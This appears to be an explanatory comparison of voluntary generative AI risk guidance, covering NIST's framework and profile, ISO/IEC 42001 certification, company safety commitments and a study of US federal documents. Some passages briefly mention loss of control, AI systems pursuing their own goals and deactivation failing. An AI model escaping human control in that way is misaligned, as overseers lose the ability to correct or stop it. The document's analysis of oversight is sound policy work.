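# Voluntary guidance for managing generative AI risk and evaluating models: how the documents compare

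## Who writes voluntary guidance on generative AI, and what kinds there are

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a request. Voluntary guidance on it consists of published documents on how an organisation can manage the risks of AI or test the underlying models. No law requires anyone to follow the documents themselves. Governments, standards bodies, companies, charities, universities and campaign groups all write such guidance. It matters because laws cover only part of what it addresses. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that most AI risk management efforts were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to turn some practices into legal requirements.

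Voluntary guidance varies widely in how much pressure it puts on companies to follow it. A company can ignore a university's recommendations without consequence, but it will find it harder to ignore a standard that its largest customer writes into contracts. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a less usual case. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the US regulator of national banks, issued this framework in November for its examiners to use when they judge how banks use AI. (US agencies have had to say "super intelligence", or SI, since a presidential order of 29 September 2026.) Although the framework is written for examiners, banks have good reason to read it too.

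Two sorts of organisation use the guidance. A developer builds a model. A deployer puts a model to use in a product or service, as a bank does when it buys access to a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and runs its customer chat on it. Some companies are both: Google builds its Gemini models and also puts them into its own search engine. Much of the guidance concerns general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which deployers build into many products. ("Foundation model" is another name for them.)

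The split matters because developers know what went into the training and can change it, while deployers know who the users are and how a wrong answer would harm them. Yet many documents cover both groups. The AI Journal's *Global AI Governance*, an August 2025 comparison of five well-known documents, treats all five as suitable for both developers and deployers. Readers then have to work out which items they have the power to carry out.

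### The kinds of guidance

A framework sets out functions and outcomes and leaves the method to the user. The best known is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF), published on 26 January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards laboratory. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations cannot be certified for following it because it is advice, not a set of formal requirements.

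A profile applies a general framework to one technology or sector. NIST published the final version of its Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) on 26 July 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Profiles can be based on different frameworks. The *Cyber AI Profile*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), applies the older NIST Cybersecurity Framework to AI, so a security team and an AI risk team in the same company may both use NIST profiles but work with different categories.

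Management-system standards cover how an organisation runs its processes, and an auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the one for AI. It covers how an organisation manages its AI work, not the quality of any particular model. IEEE 7000, which an engineers' association published in 2021, is also a standard, but The AI Journal notes that it was not designed for formal certification. It gives designers a process for building ethical values into a system.

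A code of practice is a set of detailed measures that companies sign up to, usually with oversight from a public authority. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is for developers. Signing is optional, and signatories can use the code to show that they meet the mandatory duties in the EU's AI Act.

Company commitments are promises that companies make about their own conduct. Many confusingly have "framework" in the title. Each of the 12 "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" that Bengio and colleagues counted as new or updated in 2025 is one developer's account of how it plans to manage risk as its models grow more capable. Other commitments are joint, such as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard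 (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. A control is a specific measure that reduces a risk and that a company can show to an auditor.

The accord set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a first compliance review by the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*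 (2026) also suggests that companies may pick their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. Such an audit could still be serious, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was.

The last kind of guidance is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Benchmarks count as guidance because whoever picks the items also decides what developers will try to be good at. NIST runs one such scheme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on data exclusive to the programme (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). *Measuring what Matters* (2025) makes eight recommendations for building benchmarks. The first is to define the thing to measure, and the last is to make a case for "construct validity", meaning evidence that the test measures that thing and not something else.

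### Who drafts, who pays and who can object

Government agencies mostly write guidance by publishing drafts and inviting comments. Congress told NIST to produce the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and taxpayers paid for it. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* records a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. Anyone may comment on a NIST draft, but outsiders don't vote, and the agency decides what to do with the comments.

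Two drafts are open for comment in December 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. NIST released it on 9 November and is accepting comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026), which gives readers 39 days. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) covers how to measure uplift, which is roughly how much more people can do with an AI system than without one. Readers have 90 days to comment on it, until 22 February 2027. Small organisations without a policy team will find both deadlines hard to meet, especially the first.

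Public comment can shape the details of an agency document, but the administration of the day can change its direction with one instruction. References to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change stayed in NIST's AI RMF through the whole consultation. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove them, and NIST is now revising the framework.

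ISO/IEC standards are developed differently. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission are private associations in Geneva whose members are national standards bodies, one for each country. The national bodies nominate experts to a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42, which drafts the standards. The national bodies then vote, and a draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A body that votes no must give technical reasons, and national bodies can appeal. Companies and charities have no vote, so they must persuade their national body.

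Employers usually pay for the experts' time, which favours firms that can spare staff for years of meetings. Membership fees and sales of the standards cover much of the remaining cost, which is why readers have to pay for ISO/IEC 42001, while the AI RMF is free.

Thirteen independent experts drafted the EU code, with input from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. Participants could dispute each draft, but the experts decided the wording.

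Industry bodies are funded and controlled by their members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one such body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. It publishes papers on how developers test and secure their most capable models. Its members know things about those models that nobody else does, but the papers describe the members' own conduct, and outsiders who disagree can only say so in public.

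Charities with mixed membership try to fix this by including academics and campaigners alongside companies. The Partnership on AI, which published guidance on releasing foundation models in October 2023, takes money from both companies and foundations. Health care has similar groups. The AI Journal mentions the Coalition for Health AI, whose consensus framework has led to work on a certification process with The Joint Commission, a US body that accredits hospitals. Working by consensus gives every faction some power to object, but the wording has to be a compromise that all of them can accept.

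Universities and campaign groups answer to fewer people, and grants and donations pay for most of their work. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, for example, have published a profile for general-purpose models that builds on NIST's framework. These groups can publish what they think without putting it to a vote, which may make their guidance blunter, but no member company has promised to act on it.

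### The institutes and their new names

Several public bodies in this field have changed their names, some more than once, and the literature uses both old and new names. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, charged it with writing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and with helping industry develop voluntary standards. In May 2026 NIST also renamed the consortium of companies, universities and non-profit groups that had formed around the old institute. The centre changed its name again after the September order on terminology. By October, when it co-wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, the same office was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards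 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The international network of such institutes also changed its name. Governments set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By February 2026 it was the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the founding to CAISI, although CAISI did not have that name until seven months later.

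The word "safety" no longer appears in any of these names, but work on dangerous abilities continues, as the draft on uplift suggests. The network has produced more shared guidance under its new name, including a first best-practice document, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July. Still, the emphasis has moved to measurement, which is now in the network's name. Ten governments can agree on how to run a test far more easily than on what result should stop a release.

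### Where the main documents stand

| Document | Issuer | Date | Intended user | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | NIST | January 2023 | Both | Under revision |
| Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | NIST | July 2024 | Both | Final |
| Cyber SI Profile | NCCoE | 2025–26 | Both | Draft |
| Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response | NIST, NSA and CISA | October 2026 | Mainly developers | Final, version 1.0 |
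| Adversarial Machine Learning (SP 2400-102) | NIST | November 2026 | Both | Draft, comments to 18 December |
| Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift (SP 2400-801) | NIST | November 2026 | Evaluators of models | Draft, comments to 22 February 2027 |
| Supervisory framework for banks' use of AI | OCC | November 2026 | Bank examiners; banks as deployers | Final |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | December 2023 | Both | Final |
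| IEEE 7000 | IEEE | 2021 | Engineers, mostly at developers | Final |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Commission | July 2025 | Developers | Final |
| Network best-practice document | International network | July 2026 | Evaluators of models | Final |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | White House and six companies | September 2026 | Developers | Signed; first deadlines 31 December |

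The Generative AI Profile is final, but NIST is still revising the framework it supplements. Once the revision is finished, some of the profile's references may point to text that has been moved or deleted. An organisation that based its procedures on both documents in 2024 will have to recheck those procedures.

### Why no body outranks the others

NIST is not a regulator and cannot fine a company for ignoring the AI RMF. ISO and IEC are private associations, and a country's vote for a standard does not oblige its companies to adopt it. The international network can publish what its ten members agree on, but they have given it no power. The 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, is also voluntary, even though all 194 member states endorsed it.

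Governments also issue guidance through more than one office. In the autumn of 2026, the United States alone produced a bank regulator's framework, incident practices from three agencies, two NIST drafts and a White House accord with six companies. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a president who opposes a federal law and an impasse in Congress, which could choose among these approaches by statute. The accord has no means of enforcement, though its text leaves open the possibility that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in time.

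A voluntary document therefore gains force when a law cites it, an examiner uses it, or a customer asks for the certificate. The documents have no order of rank, but their publishers and lawmakers borrow a lot from one another. The EU took its legal definition of an AI system from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and NIST has published crosswalks, tables that match the items of its framework to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and of the OECD's principles. The AI Journal concludes from this that the main documents are "complementary rather than competing". That is a fair description of their aims, but at a company with one compliance officer, the documents still compete for that person's time.

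## How the documents name and rank the risks

A company with one compliance officer will probably start with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which is free. The framework is mostly a procedure for organisations to find their own risks. NIST added a list of risks a year and a half later, but only for generative AI.

### The four functions, step by step

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has two parts. Part 1 explains how to think about risk and what makes an AI system trustworthy. Part 2, the "Core", divides each of the four functions into categories and each category into subcategories. Each subcategory describes, in a sentence or two, something that should be true of the organisation. Govern 1.6, for example, is the sixth subcategory in the first category of Govern and calls for a way to inventory AI systems. The framework has 19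 categories, and Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, counted 72 items beneath them while matching the framework to a separate set of controls.

Suppose a bank wants to put a chatbot on its website, using a model it rents from a developer. NIST's Govern function applies continuously across the whole organisation. The bank decides who is responsible for AI and keeps its inventory of AI systems up to date. It also sets its own risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will accept, because NIST does not prescribe one.

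Under Map, the bank writes down what this particular chatbot is for, who will use it and in what setting (Map 1.1), then estimates how likely each possible effect is and how large it would be (Map 5.1). Under Measure, it picks ways to test for the risks, starting with the most significant, and records any it cannot measure (Measure 1.1). Under Manage, it decides whether to reduce each high-priority risk, pass it to somebody else (such as an insurer), avoid it by dropping the feature, or accept it (Manage 1.3). It also needs a way to switch the chatbot off (Manage 2.4) and a plan for monitoring it after launch (Manage 4.1). If customers start using the chatbot for something unexpected, the bank has to go back to Map.

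The bank therefore ranks the risks itself, somewhere between Map 5.1 and Manage 1.3. NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours once in fifty conversations may be a smaller risk than one that misstates the terms of a mortgage once in five thousand. But the framework has no formula for combining the two, and it sets no level of risk above which a system must not launch.

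NIST specifies which qualities to test for. It describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair (meaning that its harmful biases are managed). Each quality has its own subcategory, from Measure 2.5 (valid and reliable) to Measure 2.11 (fair). Improving one quality can weaken another. For example, a bank that stores every conversation so that it can account for its chatbot's answers will also hold much more private information about its customers.

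### Twelve risks and 212 suggestions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) shares its main title with the parent document and is better known as the Generative AI Profile. In it NIST names twelve risks that generative AI either creates or makes worse:

1. CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
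2. Confabulation: false content stated with confidence.
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content: threats, incitement, and encouragement of self-harm or crime.
4. Data privacy: leaks of personal data, or correct guesses at it.
5. Environmental impacts: the energy and carbon cost of training and running models.
6. Harmful bias or homogenization: worse results for some groups, and outputs that are too much alike.
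7. Human-AI configuration: people who trust a system too much or too little, or grow attached to it.
8. Information integrity: easier production of false or misleading material on a large scale.
9. Information security: help for hackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself.
10. Intellectual property: unauthorised copying of protected work, and exposure of trade secrets.
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content: sexual images of children, and of adults who did not consent.
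12. Value chain and component integration: data, models and software from other companies that nobody has vetted properly.

NIST lists the twelve risks alphabetically, so their numbers are not a ranking. It named some after a harm, some after the thing harmed and some after the cause, so a single incident can fall under several. If the bank's chatbot invents a criminal record for a named customer, that is both confabulation and a privacy problem, because NIST counts false inferences about people as well as true ones. In a footnote, NIST suggests regrouping the risks into technical faults, misuse by humans and effects on society, with data privacy in all three groups.

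NIST follows the list with 212 suggested actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. It groups them under 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories and tags each action with the risks it addresses. Some actions suit only developers and others only deployers, and NIST leaves each organisation to work out which ones suit it.

The number of actions tagged with a risk does not indicate the size of that risk. More than 70 actions are tagged for information integrity, 18 for confabulation and only four for environmental impacts. The public working group that advised NIST looked at four topics: governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance, which means tracing where a piece of content came from. Provenance work falls mostly under information integrity, which is why that risk has so many actions. None of the four topics dealt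 with environmental impacts such as electricity use.

### Confabulation, from definition to action

Confabulation is NIST's term for what most people call hallucination. Some commenters told NIST that "hallucination" makes software sound human. According to NIST, confabulation occurs because generative models produce output that resembles the statistical patterns of their training data. A language model does this by predicting the next word, and the prediction may be true or false. The term also covers answers that depart from the user's request or contradict something the model produced earlier in the same exchange.

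The harm comes when somebody believes the output and acts on it. NIST's example is a summary of patient records that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. A hospital buying such a tool could follow the risk through three of the 18 actions:

- GV-1.3-002 (the second action under Govern 1.3) is to "Establish minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and to check them when deciding whether to deploy. The hospital would settle, before buying, how many wrong summaries it can tolerate.
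- MS-2.5-003 is to "Review and verify sources and citations in GAI system outputs", both before launch and afterwards. Staff would compare statements in a summary with the records they supposedly came from.
- MG-4.1-002 is to set up monitoring after deployment, "particularly for potential confabulation, CBRN, or cyber risks", and to evaluate whether the monitoring works.

GV-1.3-002 sets out a sensible order of work but gives no numbers. One hospital could allow an error in one summary out of a thousand and another in one out of twenty, and both could truthfully claim to have followed it. NIST meant organisations to have that freedom, but a hospital learns very little from a supplier's claim to "follow the profile" until it asks what the thresholds were.

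A hospital that filtered the tables for "Confabulation" would miss two actions under Map that are about accuracy. MP-2.3-001 is to compare outputs with known facts, and MP-2.3-003 is to use and document fact-checking techniques. NIST tagged both with information integrity alone, and no action under Map has the confabulation tag.

### What other lists include

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) covers a different set of eight risks: criminal use of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on the labour market, and effects on human autonomy. Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

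The two lists differ because they were chosen by nearly opposite rules. NIST kept to risks for which there was evidence in July 2024 and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems, which excludes loss of control almost by definition. Bengio and colleagues chose to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high. Their 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but they dropped these in 2026 to narrow the scope, partly because a United Nations panel was to look at broader concerns. The omission of bias is therefore not evidence that it is no longer a risk.

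A weakness of NIST's rule is that the evidence can change. In 2024, NIST concluded from the studies then available that language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine would. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The scope of NIST's own work has also changed. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the record of a May meeting of more than 400 people, deals with harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". Unintended actions by an AI system are less serious than loss of control, but the profile has no heading for either.

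Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, from May 2024, is organized by what should be in place rather than by risk. Its nine dimensions cover who is accountable, the data that goes into a model, sound practice in building and deploying it, reports of incidents, testing, security, ways to trace where content came from, research on safety and alignment, and the use of AI for the public good. Risks such as hallucination, bias and copyright infringement appear mainly as reasons for having a framework, so a company could more easily draw a to-do list from it than a list of risks.

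The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a general guide to AI governance in 2024 and an expanded one for generative AI in 2025. The expanded guide names six risks that an ordinary business could face soon after adopting a chatbot: mistakes and anthropomorphism, inaccurate answers and disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, infringement of intellectual property, loss of privacy, and embedded bias.

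China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, has the widest scope of the group. It sorts risks by whether they arise in the technology itself, in its use, or as knock-on effects on society. It includes disruption of employment, strain on resources and loss of human control. In the table below, "no" means only that the risk is not a heading or a named item in the document's list.

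| Risk | NIST profile | Bengio and colleagues | Singapore | ASEAN, expanded guide | China 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | No | Yes | As a subject for research | No | Yes |
| Effects on work | No, a passing mention | Yes | Under public good | No | Yes |
| Environmental cost | Yes | No | Under public good | No | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

How much a gap matters depends on who is using the list. A bank that worked only from Bengio and colleagues would find nothing on bias, the risk most likely to result in a court case against a lender. A developer training the most powerful models could work through all 212 of NIST's actions and find none that addresses what happens if a model stops responding to instructions. MG-2.4-004 calls for criteria for deactivating a system, and GV-1.7-001 calls for the ability to do it, but neither covers what happens if deactivation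 fails.

### A fixed list, or risk judged in context

A fixed list of risks gives every company the same headings, so none overlooks copyright and outsiders can compare their answers. But a list cannot show how much each risk matters in a given setting. NIST accepts this, and notes that the risks present will vary with the model, its training data, who has access to it and what they use it for. For example, confabulation in a hospital can injure someone, while invention may be what customers want from software that makes pictures or music.

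NIST lists the risks but declined to rank them. Instead, action GV-1.3-005 in its profile has each organisation maintain "an updated hierarchy" of its own risks. ISO/IEC 42001 also relies on context, by requiring an impact assessment. China's proposal takes a middle course, grading a system by three set factors: where it is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it.

Judging risk in context takes skill, and the people doing it often want the product to launch. The measurements are also unreliable. NIST warns that results from laboratory tests and benchmarks may not carry over to real use, and that a model's score on an exam written for humans does not prove that the model is reliable in that field. An estimate under Map 5.1 can therefore be mostly guesswork even when it looks precise.

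An organisation also cannot see some risks by looking only at its own use of a model. NIST mentions "algorithmic monocultures", in which many lenders or employers rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes at once. Each lender might reasonably rate the danger as small, yet an applicant turned down by one because of a quirk in the model would be turned down by all of them. A bank will not discover this by studying its own context, however carefully, but a shared list at least prompts it to consider the risk. The most defensible practice seems to be to find risks with a list, preferably more than one, and rank them by context.

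### The revision of the AI RMF

One of these lists may soon get shorter, because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI RMF. This is one of over 90 recommended actions that NIST (2026) counted in the plan, more than 25 of which name NIST directly.

How much the instruction removes depends on how literally NIST reads it. Measure 2.12 covers the "environmental impact and sustainability" of AI models but does not use the word "climate", so it would survive a narrow reading but not a broad one. Map 1.2, which calls for teams that reflect "demographic diversity", seems harder to keep. The instruction does not mention the Generative AI Profile, but the profile repeats 49 of the framework's subcategories word for word, and three of its twelve risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) cover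 much the same topics as the three deletions. If NIST changes only the framework, the two documents will no longer match.

The White House has defended the plan more than the deletions. *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the plan's focus on free speech and on fairness in language models. It quotes Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, on innovation and American workers. The reasoning is clearer in a companion order, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and "ideological neutrality", as Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains. An administration that thinks models lean to one side politically would naturally want the terms it associates with that side out of federal guidance too. Misinformation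 is also hard for a government to define without taking sides, which is a fair point in favour of the deletions.

The argument against deleting a word is that doing so does little about the harm. A lender whose model rejects applicants because of their race is breaking US credit law whatever NIST's framework contains, and would be better off having tested for the problem. NIST also had evidence for including bias. It limited its list to risks with an empirical basis, and for bias it cited image generators that showed too few women when asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors and judges. The argument is weaker for passages on the make-up of teams, because their link to a safer product is less direct.

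No draft of the revised framework has appeared in NIST's public notices. According to Akin Gump, White House officials expected to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, which would have meant July 2026 at the latest. In June 2026 NIST's page for the framework described it as "being revised" and listed no draft, and in August a notice above the framework's text still listed the new version as in progress. Mentions of a "draft 2.0" from April 2026 are doubtful, because NIST released a concept note that month for a different document, a profile for operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water.

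### Which risks US federal documents cover

NIST is one of many federal bodies that write about AI, so other federal documents could in principle cover the risks missing from its list. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) checked 684 federal documents on AI, dated from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, against 24 risks. The documents include laws, executive orders, agency documents and bills that never passed.

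Each document received a score from 1 to 3 for each risk. A 1 meant the document did not mention the risk, and a 2 meant it mentioned the risk in a few sentences at most, with no specific measures. A 3, "good coverage", required explicit measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. The document had to address the risk itself, so a description of an oversight board did not count as covering "governance failure" unless it explained how such a board might fail. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those mentions that score a 3.

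Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, scored the documents. The wider project behind the study had picked it as the best of several models after comparing them with expert reviewers on six documents. That is a small sample for judging whether the model can reliably score the rest, but a few misjudged documents could not explain the largest differences in the results.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | With good coverage | Depth |
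|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 332 | 73 | 22.0% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 | 40.1% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 | 27.2% |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 25 | 27.5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 42.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26.3% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5.3% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 | 19.4% |
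| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 9 | 1 | 11.1% |

None of the 24 risks reached a depth of 50%, and no document mentioned the welfare or rights of AI systems. Labour effects, which NIST left off its list, get little attention elsewhere in the federal government. NIST does list environmental harm, with four actions, but only two of the 684 documents treat it in any detail. The lowest depth figures need careful reading, because regrading a single document would double the figure for interacting AI systems. Hung and colleagues also left out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. Discrimination law, for example, binds companies that use chatbots, so existing law can cover a risk well even if these documents give it little attention.

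The study also looked for sectors that get less attention than they need. In a separate survey, 272 experts had rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to each risk, from 1 to 5. Hung and colleagues converted a rating *v* to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula (*v* − 1)/4, then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mentioned the sector. Finance had a median rating of 5 for fraud and scams, which converts to 1, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mentioned finance. The gap is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. To score each sector overall, they squared its 24 gaps, averaged the squares and took the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight.

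Finance had the largest gap of any sector. The gaps are useful only for ranking sectors, because most ratings were high and few documents mention many industries, which makes nearly every gap positive. Banks are also subject to much general regulation that the study did not count. The study's cut-off date was ten months before the US bank regulator issued its framework for examining how banks use AI, so the gap for finance may already be smaller.

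## Running an organisation to a standard, and what a certificate proves

A bank can follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework without any outsider checking its work. ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations that want that check. Its main clauses are requirements, which an auditor can compare with what the organisation does. According to its text, ISO's *Information technology* (2023), the standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services containing AI.

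### Clauses 4 to 10

The requirements start at clause 4, after the definitions. ISO uses the same clause numbers and titles in its standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001), so a company that already follows either one can extend the system it has. All of them use a cycle called plan-do-check-act, which maps onto the clauses roughly like this:

| Stage | Clause | What the organisation has to do |
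|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4. Context | Work out its role (developer, user or both), who has a stake in its AI, and which parts of the business the system covers |
| Plan | 5. Leadership | Have top management set an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| Plan | 6. Planning | Assess risks and impacts, choose controls, set objectives |
| Do | 7. Support | Provide money, skilled people and documents |
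| Do | 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and the assessments |
| Check | 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself, report to management |
| Act | 10. Improvement | Correct failures and their causes |

Clause 6, like NIST's framework, leaves the organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. It writes criteria for that decision, estimates how likely each risk is and how it would affect the organisation, individuals and societies, then ranks the risks against the criteria. The method must give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. A designated manager then approves the plan for dealing with the risks and accepts any remaining risk.

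Clause 6 also calls for an impact assessment, which starts from the people affected instead of the organisation's objectives. A chatbot that talks customers out of asking for refunds might help a company meet its sales target, so a risk assessment built around company objectives could miss the harm to customers. The impact assessment should catch this problem because it must cover the consequences for individuals, including those of foreseeable misuse. The organisation must then consider the results in its risk assessment.

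Clause 4 requires the organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it. The White House has told NIST to remove climate change from its framework, but an American company that wants an ISO certificate still has to consider the question, even if it concludes that climate change isn't relevant.

### The controls, and the statement that lists them

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts 38 controls under nine objectives in Annex A of the standard. The compliance vendor Konfirmity lists the nine groups, numbered A.2 to A.10, as AI policy, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI life cycle, data, transparency, use, and relationships with third parties.

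An organisation first decides which controls its own risks call for, then compares that selection with the 38 controls in Annex A to make sure it has missed nothing necessary. It does not have to adopt all 38, and it can add controls of its own. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives a reason for each inclusion and exclusion. A shop that rents a finished chatbot, for example, might leave out controls on designing a model because it does not design one. Expense would be a much weaker reason, since ISO ties exclusions to the risk assessment and to external requirements such as laws.

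A control on the list may still fail. ISO's definition of a control includes a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

The standard gives little detail on how to carry out either kind of assessment, but two companion standards do. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on managing AI risks, adapted from ISO's general approach to risk, and ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance on impact assessments. Organisations may use other methods, including NIST's four functions, but the companion standards have a practical advantage because the audit team has to know both.

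### From application to certificate

Private certifiers issue certificates, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Anthropic, for example, got its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Certifiers of every kind of management system follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* points out that without shared rules, organisations could get very different results depending on who audited them.

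The third companion, ISO/IEC 42006, adds rules for AI. ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) is strict about independence. A certifier may not sell its certification clients consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits under another name. The rules on experience are looser. An auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, but only one year related to AI. For a transition period of up to two years after 2025, certifiers choosing team leaders can also accept experience of three information-security audits in place of three AI audits.

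IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), from a US accreditation body, goes through the general procedure:

1. The organisation applies, stating the scope it wants, its sites, any outsourced work that matters, and who (if anyone) advised it on its management system. The certifier works out how long the audit should take.
2. In stage 1, auditors read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. They also look at whether it is planning and carrying out its internal audits and management reviews.
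3. In stage 2, auditors visit and find out whether the system works in practice. They interview staff, watch them work and read a sample of the records.
4. The auditors record each failure, called a nonconformity, against a specific requirement and with evidence. They may not suggest a cause or a solution. The organisation has to find the cause and correct it.
5. People who took no part in the audit decide on the certificate. The organisation must first have fixed every major nonconformity and have a plan for each minor one. If the certifier cannot verify a major fix within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2.
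6. The certificate normally runs for three years. Auditors return for surveillance at least once in each of the first two years, with the first visit no more than 12 months after the decision. A full recertification audit comes before the certificate expires.

Certifiers set some deadlines themselves. NQA's *Managing Non-Conformities* gives clients 10 days to respond to a major nonconformity and 90 days for a minor one. Missing a deadline can put a certificate at risk of suspension.

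The certifier has to acknowledge the audit's limits. Each audit report carries a disclaimer that the auditors worked from a sample, and IAS notes that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". Clients can also declare some material too sensitive to show, including source code and raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can audit adequately without that material. If not, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access. If the audit goes ahead without it, a customer reading the certificate usually won't know what the auditors did not see.

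### A chatbot company chooses its scope

Suppose a company of 150 people sells online shops a customer-service chatbot built on a model rented from a large developer. Last year it bought a start-up that makes a voice agent for phone calls, and its personnel department uses an AI tool to sort job applications. A big customer wants to see an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by the spring, so the company limits the scope to the management system behind the chatbot, which it can get ready in time.

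The standard leaves this choice to the company, provided that it considers its circumstances and what interested parties require. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, covered all its core AI features but left two recent acquisitions to be added later, according to Moissinac's *Zendesk achieves ISO 42001 certification* (2025). ServiceNow, a business software company, limits its certificate to the system supporting its own AI products, in its roles as AI producer and AI provider. *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, by the accounting and advisory firm BDO, describes some companies starting with a core set of services and adding others over time. Only some include their own internal use of AI.

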